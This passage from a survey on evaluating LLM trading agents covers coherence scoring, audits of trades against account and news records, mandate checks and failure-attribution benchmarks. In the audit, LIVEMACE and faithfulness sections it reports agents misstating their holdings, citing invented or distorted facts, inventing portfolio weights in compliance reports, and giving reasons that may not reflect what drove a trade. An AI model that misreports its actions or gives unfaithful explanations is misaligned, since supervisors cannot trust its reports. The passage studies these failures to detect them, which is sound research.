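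The judge is a model that reads the agent's stated analysis, the strongest signals, the proposed changes and the final target weights. It rates from 1 to 5 how well the allocation follows from the analysis and signals, and is told to ignore profit. The rating is then rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. For each test, Qu and Chen used a judge from outside the tested group, with MiniMax-M3 judging the backtest and GLM-5.2 judging the live test.

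The stating-versus-doing gap is the agreement score minus the judge's score, averaged across the agents.

| | Agreement score | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 0.58 | 0.28 | +0.30 |
| Live | 0.63 | 0.40 | +0.23 |

The agreement score compares trades with a formula that Qu and Chen chose and ignores the agent's own analysis, so the gap, despite its name, doesn't directly compare what agents stated with what they did. This makes its size hard to interpret. An agent with perfect agreement and a judge's rating of 4 out of 5 would have a gap of 0.25, about the same as these agents, although it would be much more coherent. An agent with 0.3 on both scores would have no gap. Judges also differ in strictness, by up to about one rating point (worth 0.25) in a small comparison. Qu and Chen therefore treat the gap as a description, not a calibrated measure.

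The judge's score is more informative on its own. It averaged only 2.1 out of 5 in the backtest, and the judge's written reasons point to specific contradictions:

- One agent's analysis called for reducing Tesla, but the agent increased its weight by 1.7 points.
- Another agent gave Caterpillar and Linde almost equal weights, although their signal scores were +3.74 and −3.59.
- A third recommended Broadcom and Goldman Sachs, among others, and held Procter & Gamble and Amazon.
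- A fourth put 12% in the stock it had the worst signals for and 0.2% in the one with the best.

Some of these contradictions may come from the software around the agent. An optimiser first suggests weights, the agent adjusts them, and a program then forces the result to meet the portfolio's limits. The judge rates the final weights, so an optimiser that evens out the agent's preferences can make the agent look incoherent. The trace stores the agent's adjustments before and after the limits apply. If the agent proposed buying more Tesla, the developer should work on its allocation instructions, but if it proposed selling, the fault is in the later software.

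Coherence was higher in autonomous mode in ten of the eleven comparisons between modes, including all six in the live test. A single agent may lose less information between analysis and allocation than six agents that pass summaries to each other, but the modes differ in other ways too.

In some live rounds, the analysis never reached the allocation stage. In autonomous mode, Gemini-3.5-Flash left its portfolio unchanged on 9 of the 18 days. On one of them it had a complete argument for holding ten stocks, but it used up its tool calls before submitting any weights. MiniMax-M3 left its portfolio unchanged on 8 days because its output had the wrong format. Qu and Chen then changed the software to correct formatting errors and to retry failed decisions with a description of the error. The two models had failed to trade in 17 of 24 rounds before the change, and they traded in all 12 rounds after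 it. Several changes took effect together and there was no control group, but the models stayed the same.

### Process scores and Sharpe ratios

The table gives the backtest results, averaged over repeated runs where there were any.

| Model | Mode | Sharpe ratio | Coherence | Acuity | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Structured | 2.99 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 72.9 |
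| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured | 3.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Structured | 2.62 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Autonomous | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Structured | 2.31 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Autonomous | 1.92 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Autonomous | 1.20 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.99 | 39.9 |
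| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Autonomous | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Autonomous | 1.75 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.95 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Structured | 9.82 | 0.33 | −0.79 | 0.19 | 30.7 |

Qwen3 in structured mode had by far the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, but it completed only 5 of 26 rounds, so the ratio covers about ten weeks of trading in a rising market. In seven attempts it never got past round 10, because it kept calling the same analysis tools until it reached its text limit. The reliability score reflects the incomplete run, but a count of completed rounds would also show it.

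Measuring reliability is more useful for Gemini's structured agent because it catches formatting errors that don't show up in the agent's return. The agent finished every round and had a respectable Sharpe ratio of 2.31, but in about 10 of its 26 rounds it produced at least one output in the wrong format, and the software recovered by prompting it again.

Among the nine combinations that finished, process and returns agree more than Qu and Chen suggest. The rank correlation between the composite score and the Sharpe ratio is 0.87, partly because structured agents generally did better on both measures. DeepSeek-V3.1 in structured mode had the best composite score and the second-highest Sharpe ratio, although Qu and Chen emphasise that it was only "mid-pack" on the latter. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.22 below Haiku's, a small difference for a one-year record.

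Coherence alone had a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the Sharpe ratio, but nine combinations are too few to distinguish that from zero. Of the nine, Haiku's structured agent had the lowest coherence and the highest Sharpe ratio.

Haiku's acuity of 0.44 is far above the −0.07 to 0.08 that eight of the ten combinations scored, but it comes from a single round. Acuity can be measured only in rounds with at least three proposed trades, and this agent had one such round in all five runs. Acuity makes up a fifth of the composite, so that round may also have raised Haiku's overall score.

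### Removing parts of the agent

Qu and Chen also removed parts of the structured Gemini agent to see what each contributed. The complete agent had a Sharpe ratio of 2.26, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across identical runs.

| Part removed | Average change in Sharpe ratio | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection on past trades | +0.09 | −0.16 to +0.39 |
| News sentiment | +0.12 | −0.34 to +0.59 |
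| Advanced quantitative tools | +0.16 | −0.06 to +0.32 |
| Cost modelling | +0.37 | +0.36 to +0.39 |
| Memory | +0.52 | +0.24 to +0.72 |
| Economic data | +0.66 | +0.33 to +1.06 |
| News, economic data and quantitative tools | +0.16 | −0.18 to +0.36 |
| Memory and reflection | +0.53 | +0.12 to +0.78 |
| Cost modelling and planned execution | +0.19 | +0.04 to +0.44 |
| Everything except the mandate and cost-aware execution | +0.26 | −0.40 to +0.66 |

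Three averages are above 0.42, but the range of runs for every removal overlapped the ±0.42 band. The test could easily have missed real effects. With three runs of each version, run-to-run variation alone gives the difference between two versions a standard error of 0.42 × √(2/3) = 0.34, so only a change of about 0.7 or more would stand out.

Every average change is positive, as if the agent did better without each of its parts. The runs of the complete agent may have been slightly unlucky, which would raise all ten differences together.

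The effects on the agent's process were clearer. With almost everything removed, the agent did about half as much analysis, considered half as many signals and looked for no new stocks. Some of this is automatic, because the agent can't use the tools that were removed. Qu and Chen also say acuity collapsed to −0.01 without news, economic data and quantitative tools, but the same model with all its parts had scored only 0.07 in the main backtest.

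The trades may have depended little on the analysis, or almost any portfolio of large American stocks may have done well in a year when the S&P 500 fund rose 27%. Measuring how the removals affected coherence would help distinguish these explanations, but Qu and Chen leave that to later work.

### Finer tasks for analyst agents

*Toward Expert Investment Teams* links a team's performance to how well analysis passes from one agent to the next. It compares two ways of instructing the team's technical analyst, which studies price movements, and its quantitative analyst, which studies company accounts. In the coarse version, they receive raw prices and accounting figures, while in the fine version they receive the indicators and ratios a professional would calculate, such as momentum and return on equity.

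Both teams ran on GPT-4o and traded monthly from September 2023 to November 2025. They bought the stocks with the highest scores and bet against those with the lowest. Over 50 runs of each version, the fine version's median Sharpe ratio was 0.08 to 0.26 higher for portfolios of 20 to 50 stocks. For portfolios of 10 stocks, it was 0.12 lower, a difference within run-to-run noise.

The researchers then measured how similar each analyst's report was to that of the sector agent, which combines the reports before they reach the manager. For the technical analyst, similarity rose from 0.397 in the coarse version to 0.419 in the fine one. No other analyst's similarity changed by more than 0.006. Removing the technical analyst from the fine version lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.40 to 0.66 for portfolios of 20 or more stocks, while removing any other analyst raised it.

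From this, *Toward Expert Investment Teams* concludes that agreement between analysis and later decisions is critical to performance. But the similarity measure compares reports with other reports, not with the manager's decisions. Two reports can also be similar because both discuss momentum, while drawing opposite conclusions from it. The removals are better evidence that the technical analyst mattered. However, all 50 runs traded the same 27 months, so they don't average out luck in the market. The fine version also did the model's arithmetic for it, which could have improved the analysis.

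### Whether the stated reasoning drove the decision

An agent's written reasons may not be why it traded. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. An agent might choose a stock because the name is familiar and then write a paragraph about the company's earnings. The trade would match the paragraph, so the agent would look coherent.

Models' stated reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite research in which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time. In their own experiment, they planted an error in one step of a small model's reasoning and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On school mathematics, the model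 mostly reached the right answer regardless of the altered step.

When a task depends on reasoning, an agent's written reasoning can determine its action. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) with an agent that had to move files without touching locked ones. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 test cases. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning written for an unlocked file, it moved the file in 43 of them. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly in this test, but swapping its reasoning had little effect when the lock had changed during the task.

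Later parts of an explanation may only justify a choice the model has already made. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points as it moved through a grid and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and almost always before a decision appeared in the text. The text still influenced the model's choice, since reasoning transplanted from another decision redirected it.

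Explanations also contain useful information about behaviour in general. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them.

The experiments that altered reasoning used fairly small models and simple tasks, so they can't establish how often a trading agent's reasons are faithful. An evaluator can test a particular agent by varying its news, prices and holdings to see which of them change its trades. Ross and Lo (2026) used a similar method in *One Size Fits None*. They gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for a portfolio and an explanation for each, then fitted statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics. For most of the GPT models, the client's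 stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income counted for very little.

An evaluator can also change the reasoning directly. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. In the chipmaker example, the evaluator could replace "sales will probably disappoint" with "sales will probably rise". If the agent still sells, that sentence probably didn't drive the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run in tests like this.

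A low coherence score points to a fault even if the agent's stated reasons aren't faithful. If the agent writes that it should sell Tesla and then buys more, the analysis, the trade, or both must be wrong, and a person supervising the agent can't rely on its explanations. A high score is weaker evidence, because an agent that writes its reasons to fit its trades will also look coherent.

A high score is stronger evidence that trades follow from the analysis if the agent wrote the analysis in one model call and chose the portfolio weights in a later one, as in *MemTrial*. The later call can't have shaped the earlier text, so a mismatch means that a later stage ignored or overrode the analysis. A match still doesn't prove that the analysis drove the trade, because a model that favours famous companies may praise them in one call and buy them in the next.

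## Checking decisions against evidence, orders and account records

An agent's trades can follow from its analysis even when the analysis is factually wrong. An agent might buy a company's shares because it wrote that profits have doubled, when the company has only forecast this. Or it might order 5,000 shares instead of 500 and continue as if it owned 500. An evaluator can find such mistakes by comparing what the agent wrote with records it didn't write, such as the news article, the order confirmation and the account balance. Most of these comparisons don't require judging whether the trade was wise.

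*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 models in this way. The models traded shares in ten companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, which lists mainly technology firms, from 2 March to 30 June 2026. Each model started with one million yuan in a simulated account and made three decisions a day for 82 trading days, for a total of 3,198 decisions across all models. All had access to the same prices, news and company announcements. At each decision, they could trade or hold, and had to submit a report giving their trades, sources and reasons.

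### Reconstructing the trades

An agent's report of what it bought may be wrong, so Liu and colleagues started from the account. If an agent held q⁻ shares of a company before a decision and q⁺ afterwards, its net trade was

Δq = q⁺ − q⁻.

They checked the change in the agent's holdings against the simulator's records of completed purchases and sales, then compared it with the agent's report, the order the agent sent and the simulator's reply. If an agent reports buying 1,000 shares, but its order, the reply and the change in its holdings all show 100, the mistake is in the report.

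The first of three groups of checks consists of these comparisons and a check that a valid report exists. The second group covers evidence, and the third covers the agent's knowledge of its own account and earlier decisions. The table pools the results for the 1,070 decisions with audited trades, which Liu and colleagues call trading points. A "gap" is either a confirmed defect or a check that the records couldn't settle.

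| Group | Check | Points with a gap | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Did the agent submit a valid report? | 1.1% | Output format |
| Execution | Does the report match the change in holdings? | 7.6% | Reporting or execution |
| Execution | Does the order match the change in holdings? | 6.6% | Execution |
| Execution | Does the simulator's reply match the change in holdings? | 5.2% | Trading software |
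| Evidence | Do the cited sources support the stated facts and the trade? | 34.3% | Analysis |
| Evidence | Did the agent address the important facts? | 49.7% | Analysis |
| Account | Are statements about holdings, cash and profits correct? | 14.7% | Analysis or allocation |
| Account | Does the agent explain changes since its last trade in the stock? | 8.8% | Signal |

The last column gives only a starting point. An agent that misstates its cash has misread the account, but the error may do no damage until allocation uses the wrong figure to size a trade. An agent may also have considered an important fact without writing it down. A mismatch between the simulator's reply and the account is harder to blame on the agent, which writes neither record.

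### How the annotators judged the evidence

Software could run the execution checks, but people had to judge the other four. Two of the paper's authors, both with a background in finance, independently labelled 1,384 trades and 1,293 pairs of successive trades. Two outside practitioners then helped settle disagreements over the labels.

In the source check, annotators looked for invented or distorted facts and for sources that contradicted the trade. One agent described forecast profits as earnings already made. Another treated a stock's trading volume as proof that money was flowing into it.

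To check for omitted facts, annotators listed the important facts in the material available at the time of the decision. They finalized this list before seeing the agent's report, its trade or any later prices. An agent could pass without repeating every fact, for example by explaining why a piece of bad news didn't change its view.

The two annotators agreed on 95.8% of labels on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.90 for sources, 0.95 for omitted facts and 0.93 for account statements. For successive trades it was only 0.49. The annotators agreed on 94.4% of those pairs, but they called nearly all of them coherent, so chance alone would produce 89.1% agreement:

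(0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) = 0.49.

One annotator found 15 partly coherent pairs and the other found 77, with only 10 in common. The figure for unexplained changes is therefore much less reliable than the others.

High agreement doesn't show that the standard was reasonable. A second round of annotation used news packets averaging 79 items, mostly headlines. If an agent misses one important headline among 79, that counts as a gap, although a human analyst might well miss it too.

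### Gaps and returns

Of the 1,070 trading points, 781 (72.99%) had at least one gap. Few of these points had a gap only because of unsettled checks, since 751 points (70.2%) had a confirmed defect.

| Model | Return | Execution gaps | Evidence gaps | Account gaps | Any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.84% | 2.4% | 65.0% | 8.9% | 68.3% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 8.48% | 20.8% | 75.5% | 41.5% | 84.9% |
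| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.50% | 10.8% | 72.5% | 15.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.38% | 14.3% | 76.8% | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.00% | 11.6% | 76.9% | 53.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 5.46% | 2.3% | 55.8% | 16.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.53% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 4.3% | 69.6% |
| GLM 4.7 | 2.64% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 76.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 1.41% | 4.4% | 60.3% | 19.1% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.43% | 5.6% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
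| Qwen3 235B | −1.85% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.59% | 11.9% | 69.0% | 17.9% | 76.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return but had gaps at 68.3% of its trading points, while GPT-5.2 lost money despite having the fewest gaps. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between return and overall gap rate is about 0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models and only four months of trading.

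The thirteenth model, GPT-5.1, never traded, so it had no trading points to audit. Decisions to hold went through only the execution checks, so an agent that misread a filing and wrongly held its shares would pass. Counting every decision, including decisions to hold, lowers the overall gap rate to 28.5%.

Agents can also avoid gaps by making fewer checkable statements about their accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made such statements in 97% of its trades, and 71 of these 178 trades contained a confirmed error. DeepSeek V3.1 had no errors but made such statements in only 24% of its trades. GPT-5.2 also had no errors, which is more impressive because it made such statements in 70% of its trades.

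The execution and account errors may disappear as models improve. Liu and colleagues later ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on the same 246 decision times. None of its 96 trades had execution or account errors, but 41 had evidence gaps. Its developer would have good reason to focus on how the model uses sources rather than on order handling.

### Removing the flagged trades

Liu and colleagues deleted the trades with gaps and recalculated each account to see whether those trades had cost the agents money. They kept the other trades at their original times and sizes as far as the new cash and holdings allowed. This is a limited form of counterfactual replay, because the agent can't react to its changed account.

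Removing trades with execution gaps raised returns by an average of 3.65 percentage points across the 12 models. The average gain was 8.86 points from removing trades with evidence gaps and 6.11 from removing those with account gaps. Removing only trades with confirmed defects gave similar gains for execution (3.50) and evidence (9.13), but a smaller gain for the account group (4.63).

However, deleting trades also changes how much stock an account holds. Deleting purchases reduces that amount, but 563 of the 849 trades with evidence gaps were sales, so the edited accounts probably held more stock for longer. If those stocks then rose, the accounts would gain whether or not the deleted sales had been careless.

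Deleting the same number of trades at random is a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues did this 1,000 times, matching the number of purchases and sales for each model.

| Group of gaps | Trades deleted | Change from deleting flagged trades | Average change from deleting random trades | Middle 95% of random results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 132 | +3.65 | +1.78 | −1.37 to +5.39 |
| Evidence | 849 | +8.86 | +5.32 | −0.08 to +11.26 |
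| Account | 225 | +6.11 | +4.09 | +0.12 to +8.32 |
| All | 948 | +7.65 | +4.89 | −0.89 to +11.11 |

Random deletion produced about half to two-thirds of each gain, and every gain from the audit was within the range of results from random deletion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trades with gaps earned less than other trades.

The evidence group did better on measures that account for risk. Deleting its trades raised the average Calmar ratio (annual return divided by maximum drawdown) by 2.68, compared with 0.08 for random deletion. The Calmar improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.04), but the Sharpe ratio improvement did not (p = 0.20). All the random-deletion versions used the same four months of prices, so the comparison doesn't establish what would happen in another market.

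The effect of deleting trades with evidence gaps varied widely between models. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's return from 7.50% to 36.19% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 10.84% to 2.04%. GPT-6 Sol's return rose from 4.85% to 38.28%, but 28 of its 41 deleted trades were sales, and its maximum drawdown nearly doubled to 15.0%. When Liu and colleagues deleted only GPT-6 Sol's confirmed defects, one chip company, Montage Technology, accounted for more than the entire gain. Much of the improvement may have come from keeping the agent from selling one stock that did well.

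A false citation is a defect even if the trade makes money, because a supervisor who relies on it will approve trades for reasons that aren't true. The replay provides little evidence that correcting such defects would raise returns.

### Errors in the records

An evaluator who checks decisions against records can blame the wrong component if the records are wrong. In *AllPath*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe several examples from an agent that paper-traded through a real broker's system.

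In one case, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and the software recorded the order as submitted. The software used up five single-use trading rules this way, on trades that never happened. In another case, the software displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade. The operator believed for 17 hours that the trade had gone through on Monday afternoon, but the broker completed it on Tuesday morning. An evaluator using only the agent's log would get the holdings wrong in both cases, so evaluators should regularly compare the log with the broker's account.

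A risk limit can also appear in the records without having any effect. One AllPath strategy expressed its position size limits in percent but its target weight as a decimal. The software compared a weight such as 0.2 (20%) with a limit of 12 (12%), so the position always appeared small enough. The agent found the error in a nightly review, and the operator approved the correction.

### Data timestamps

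A fact can be true and correctly cited but not yet public at the time of the simulated trade. *OpenPM* hides such facts from the agent by giving every record an availability time and withholding it until then. A company's quarter may end on 31 March, but the agent can't see the accounts until the American securities regulator has accepted the filing, perhaps weeks later. News becomes visible 30 minutes after publication. Economic statistics appear in the version available on the simulated date, without later revisions.

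These timestamps can't remove information a model learned in training, so OpenPM also issues a certificate that compares each model's knowledge cutoff with the start of the test. All five models that set portfolio weights passed, although Claude Opus 4.7's cutoff was only about two months before the test. Without both precautions, an evaluator might mistake the effect of leaked information for skill in the analysis stage.

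OpenPM also saves each stage's output, which helps to locate where agents differ. In one test, the analysts ranked Intel second out of 50 stocks. Given identical analysis, GPT-5 put 8.5% of its portfolio in Intel, while GPT-4o-mini left it out. Intel then accounted for $104,000 of GPT-5's $110,000 profit, and GPT-4o-mini made about $3,000. The agents diverged at allocation, but calling GPT-4o-mini's choice a mistake because Intel rose would be judging it in hindsight.

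### Written mandates

A mandate is a client's instructions about risk, such as "conservative" or "no more than 20 stocks". *OpenPM* converts these into numerical limits. "Conservative" means at most 5% in any stock, at most 30 stocks and at least 10% in cash, while "balanced" allows up to 10% in any stock and up to 20 stocks. A language model translates free-form instructions into the same kinds of limits. If the instructions are contradictory or the translation is uncertain, the software flags them and uses the balanced limits. A cautious client with a badly worded mandate could get a riskier portfolio than intended, even if every later check passes.

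The models proposed 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, and none exceeded its limits on position size or number of stocks. The rule-based check still reduced positions in 37 of them to meet separate limits on stocks that are harder to trade. The models had no direct access to those limits, so counting the reductions as failures to follow instructions would wrongly attribute a fault to the allocation stage. An evaluator should compare the weights the agent proposed with those that reached the account. A breach in the proposed weights is an allocation fault, and if it reaches the account, risk control has failed too.

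*FinSkillBench* (2026) includes 40 tasks in which an agent checks a portfolio against a mandate of four to six rules. The agent may have to find the largest position, add up the weights in each sector and calculate how sensitive the portfolio is to market movements.

An agent's checks of its own compliance can be wrong or missing from its reasoning. *LIVEMACE* used a rule-checking program to test agents' statements about whether they had complied with their rules. In one round, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that Ether and Solana made up 15.10% and 15.43% of its portfolio, above the 15% limit, and traded to correct this. The program found no breach. The agent knew the rule but had invented the weights, so it needed correct account figures more than a reminder of the rule. In another round, the agent broke no rules but never mentioned them in thirty turns of reasoning, so its trace contained no evidence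 that it had considered them.

Following a mandate can also lower returns. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents that kept to a mandate on about 95% of days. They earned about 41% over the test period, compared with 92% to 116% for agents trained without constraints. Ranking by return would therefore favour the agents that did not follow the client's mandate. The unconstrained agents' returns also varied more between otherwise identical training runs, by about ±55 percentage points compared with at most ±9 for the constrained agents.

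### Rejected orders and correlated holdings

Xue's test system, TradeArena, records an agent's target portfolio weights, any changes risk control makes to them, and every completed, partial or rejected order. Rejected orders reveal problems that returns can hide. In 120 simulated markets, a rule-based agent earned 4.5 percentage points more on average without risk checks, but had 38 more orders rejected per market. A developer who saw only those returns would have had reason to remove the checks. On five years of real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether, however, removing them raised the number of rejected orders from 62 to 221 and lowered the return from 13.6% to 7.5%.

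Xue also wrote a program to flag unsupported claims in an agent's reasons, such as references to news it had never received. In two 52-week tests without risk checks, decisions with more such claims tended to have more rejected orders, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.26. The standard error of a correlation over 52 decisions is about 0.14, so this is weak evidence that the flagged claims led to bad orders.

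The hourly test with 51 American stocks checked whether agents mistakenly treated related holdings as separate bets. The returns of Alphabet's two main share classes, for example, had a correlation of 0.994. At one point GPT-5.5 proposed putting a combined 160% of its portfolio in the two classes, which would have required borrowing. Risk control cut this to 9.5%.

The cut alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 ignored the correlation, because risk control limited each stock to 8% and would have made a similar cut for two unrelated companies. The number of cuts isn't a good measure either, since a simple buy-and-hold portfolio had 2,040 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 1,200. The models' written reasons are better evidence, because they rarely mentioned correlation or diversification.

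A limit on each stock can also miss this fault. If two stocks have the same volatility σ and a correlation of ρ, holding a weight w in each gives a combined standard deviation of

wσ√(2(1 + ρ)).

An 8% position in each of Alphabet's two share classes has the same risk as a single 16% position, although each holding is within the 8% limit. If the two stocks were unrelated, the risk would equal that of a single 11.3% position. The allocation stage chose the overlapping positions, but a developer would also need to change risk control to limit groups of closely related stocks.

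## Finding the step that caused a failure

Checks against records often find several defects in one trace, some of which may not have contributed to the loss. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the stage, step or agent responsible for a bad outcome. Most research on it covers agents that answer questions, write code or serve customers, where a program can check whether the task succeeded. The same definitions and methods can be applied to trading, though trading adds some difficulties.

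### Four ways to choose the step

Suppose an agent manages $100,000, and losing more than $1,000 in a week counts as a failure. The agent takes six steps, and an evaluator gives each stage a score from 0 to 1.

| Step | Stage | What the agent does | Stage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis | Misquotes a chipmaker's revenue from two years ago, a figure it never uses again | 0.6 |
| 2 | Analysis | Reads that two customers have cut their orders, but writes that they have raised them | 0.6 |
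| 3 | Signal | Chooses "buy" | 0.9 |
| 4 | Allocation | Sets a 10% position | 0.9 |
| 5 | Execution | Sends two malformed orders, then buys $10,000 of shares at the intended price | 0.2 |
| 6 | Risk control | Keeps the shares at the close, although they have fallen 3% and its rule requires a sale | 0.5 |

Overnight the chipmaker warns of weak sales, and its shares open 20% below the purchase price. The agent has lost $2,000.

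The first error, the revenue figure in step 1, was harmless. Execution scored lowest, but the malformed orders cost nothing. Correcting step 2 would have prevented the purchase. Step 6 was the last chance to stay within the limit, since a sale at the close would have lost only $300.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction turns failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after correcting the mistake at step t. The responsible step is the earliest decisive error:

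t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this always makes the first error the decisive one, here the revenue figure, because a run will succeed if that error is fixed and every later step is correct. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system continue by itself from the corrected step. An agent with the right revenue figure would probably still misread the orders, so step 2 becomes the decisive error.

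Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min{t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}.

That is step 6. They also blame a later component if it was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, which again points to risk control.

A looser test in *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements would have led to success. Trying more replacements can therefore add responsible steps but not remove any. Five of the six steps could qualify, including position sizing, since a 4% position would have lost only $800.

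*DCFA* (2026) favours the decisive error as the most useful one to fix. In this trace, a developer should probably fix both the reading of the news and the broken risk rule, since the agent will also need the rule when it reads the news correctly but is unlucky.

These definitions need a clear line between success and failure, which a return doesn't provide. If the developer counted any loss as a failure and the shares fell from the moment of purchase, failure would become inevitable at step 5 instead of step 6.

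Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed customer-service runs from τ-bench. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a change that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while the task could still be completed. A trading agent that holds cash through a three-month rally fails similarly, because each day's decision to wait costs a little and no single day explains the result.

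### Naming the step from a log

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions that required tools such as a web browser. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. The models read the log all at once, read it one step at a time, or narrowed it down by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The logs from a hand-built system were longer, and the best step accuracy on them was 8.77%.

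Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
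| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The percentages imply test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs. A step accuracy of 36% on 28 logs has a standard error of about 9 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The improvement since 2025 is large enough to be real, but these models still name the wrong step in most of the long logs.

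Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may contain more information about a failure than their answers show. When asked, Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step in at most 14% of short logs, while a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations found it in 48%. The researchers raised the model's own accuracy to 30% by strengthening the connection between the parts that locate the failure and the parts that write the answer. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled failures from the same benchmark, so some of its success may come from learning where annotators tend to place the blame.

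Fuller traces also help locate the step that failed. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from those logs. In the chipmaker example, such a log would contain the claim that customers had raised their orders but might omit the article reporting the cuts.

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes each agent's inputs and settings and a rerunnable copy of the system. The table shows how accuracy changed as an agent investigating the failures received more evidence.

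| Evidence | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and settings | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Most of the gain came from the fuller trace. Testing candidate steps by replaying them under changed conditions located only about six more failures out of 220.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% when the mistake was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. This is discouraging for trading, where an agent might misread a filing weeks before the loss appears. Human experts also disagreed about some steps, with an initial Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

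Training a model specifically for attribution can raise accuracy further. ReCast, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, recognises faulty steps from a language model's activations. It beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 points on Who&When's short logs and 9.19 on its long ones.

### Shortcuts in attribution benchmarks

A method can score well on these benchmarks without diagnosing anything. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their data. When an agent gives up, there is no decisive step, so by convention annotators mark the point where it stopped, which is usually near the end. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, naming the last step did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

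Artificial errors create other shortcuts. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that its designers made by inserting an error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these from the game-playing agent ALFAgent. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time.

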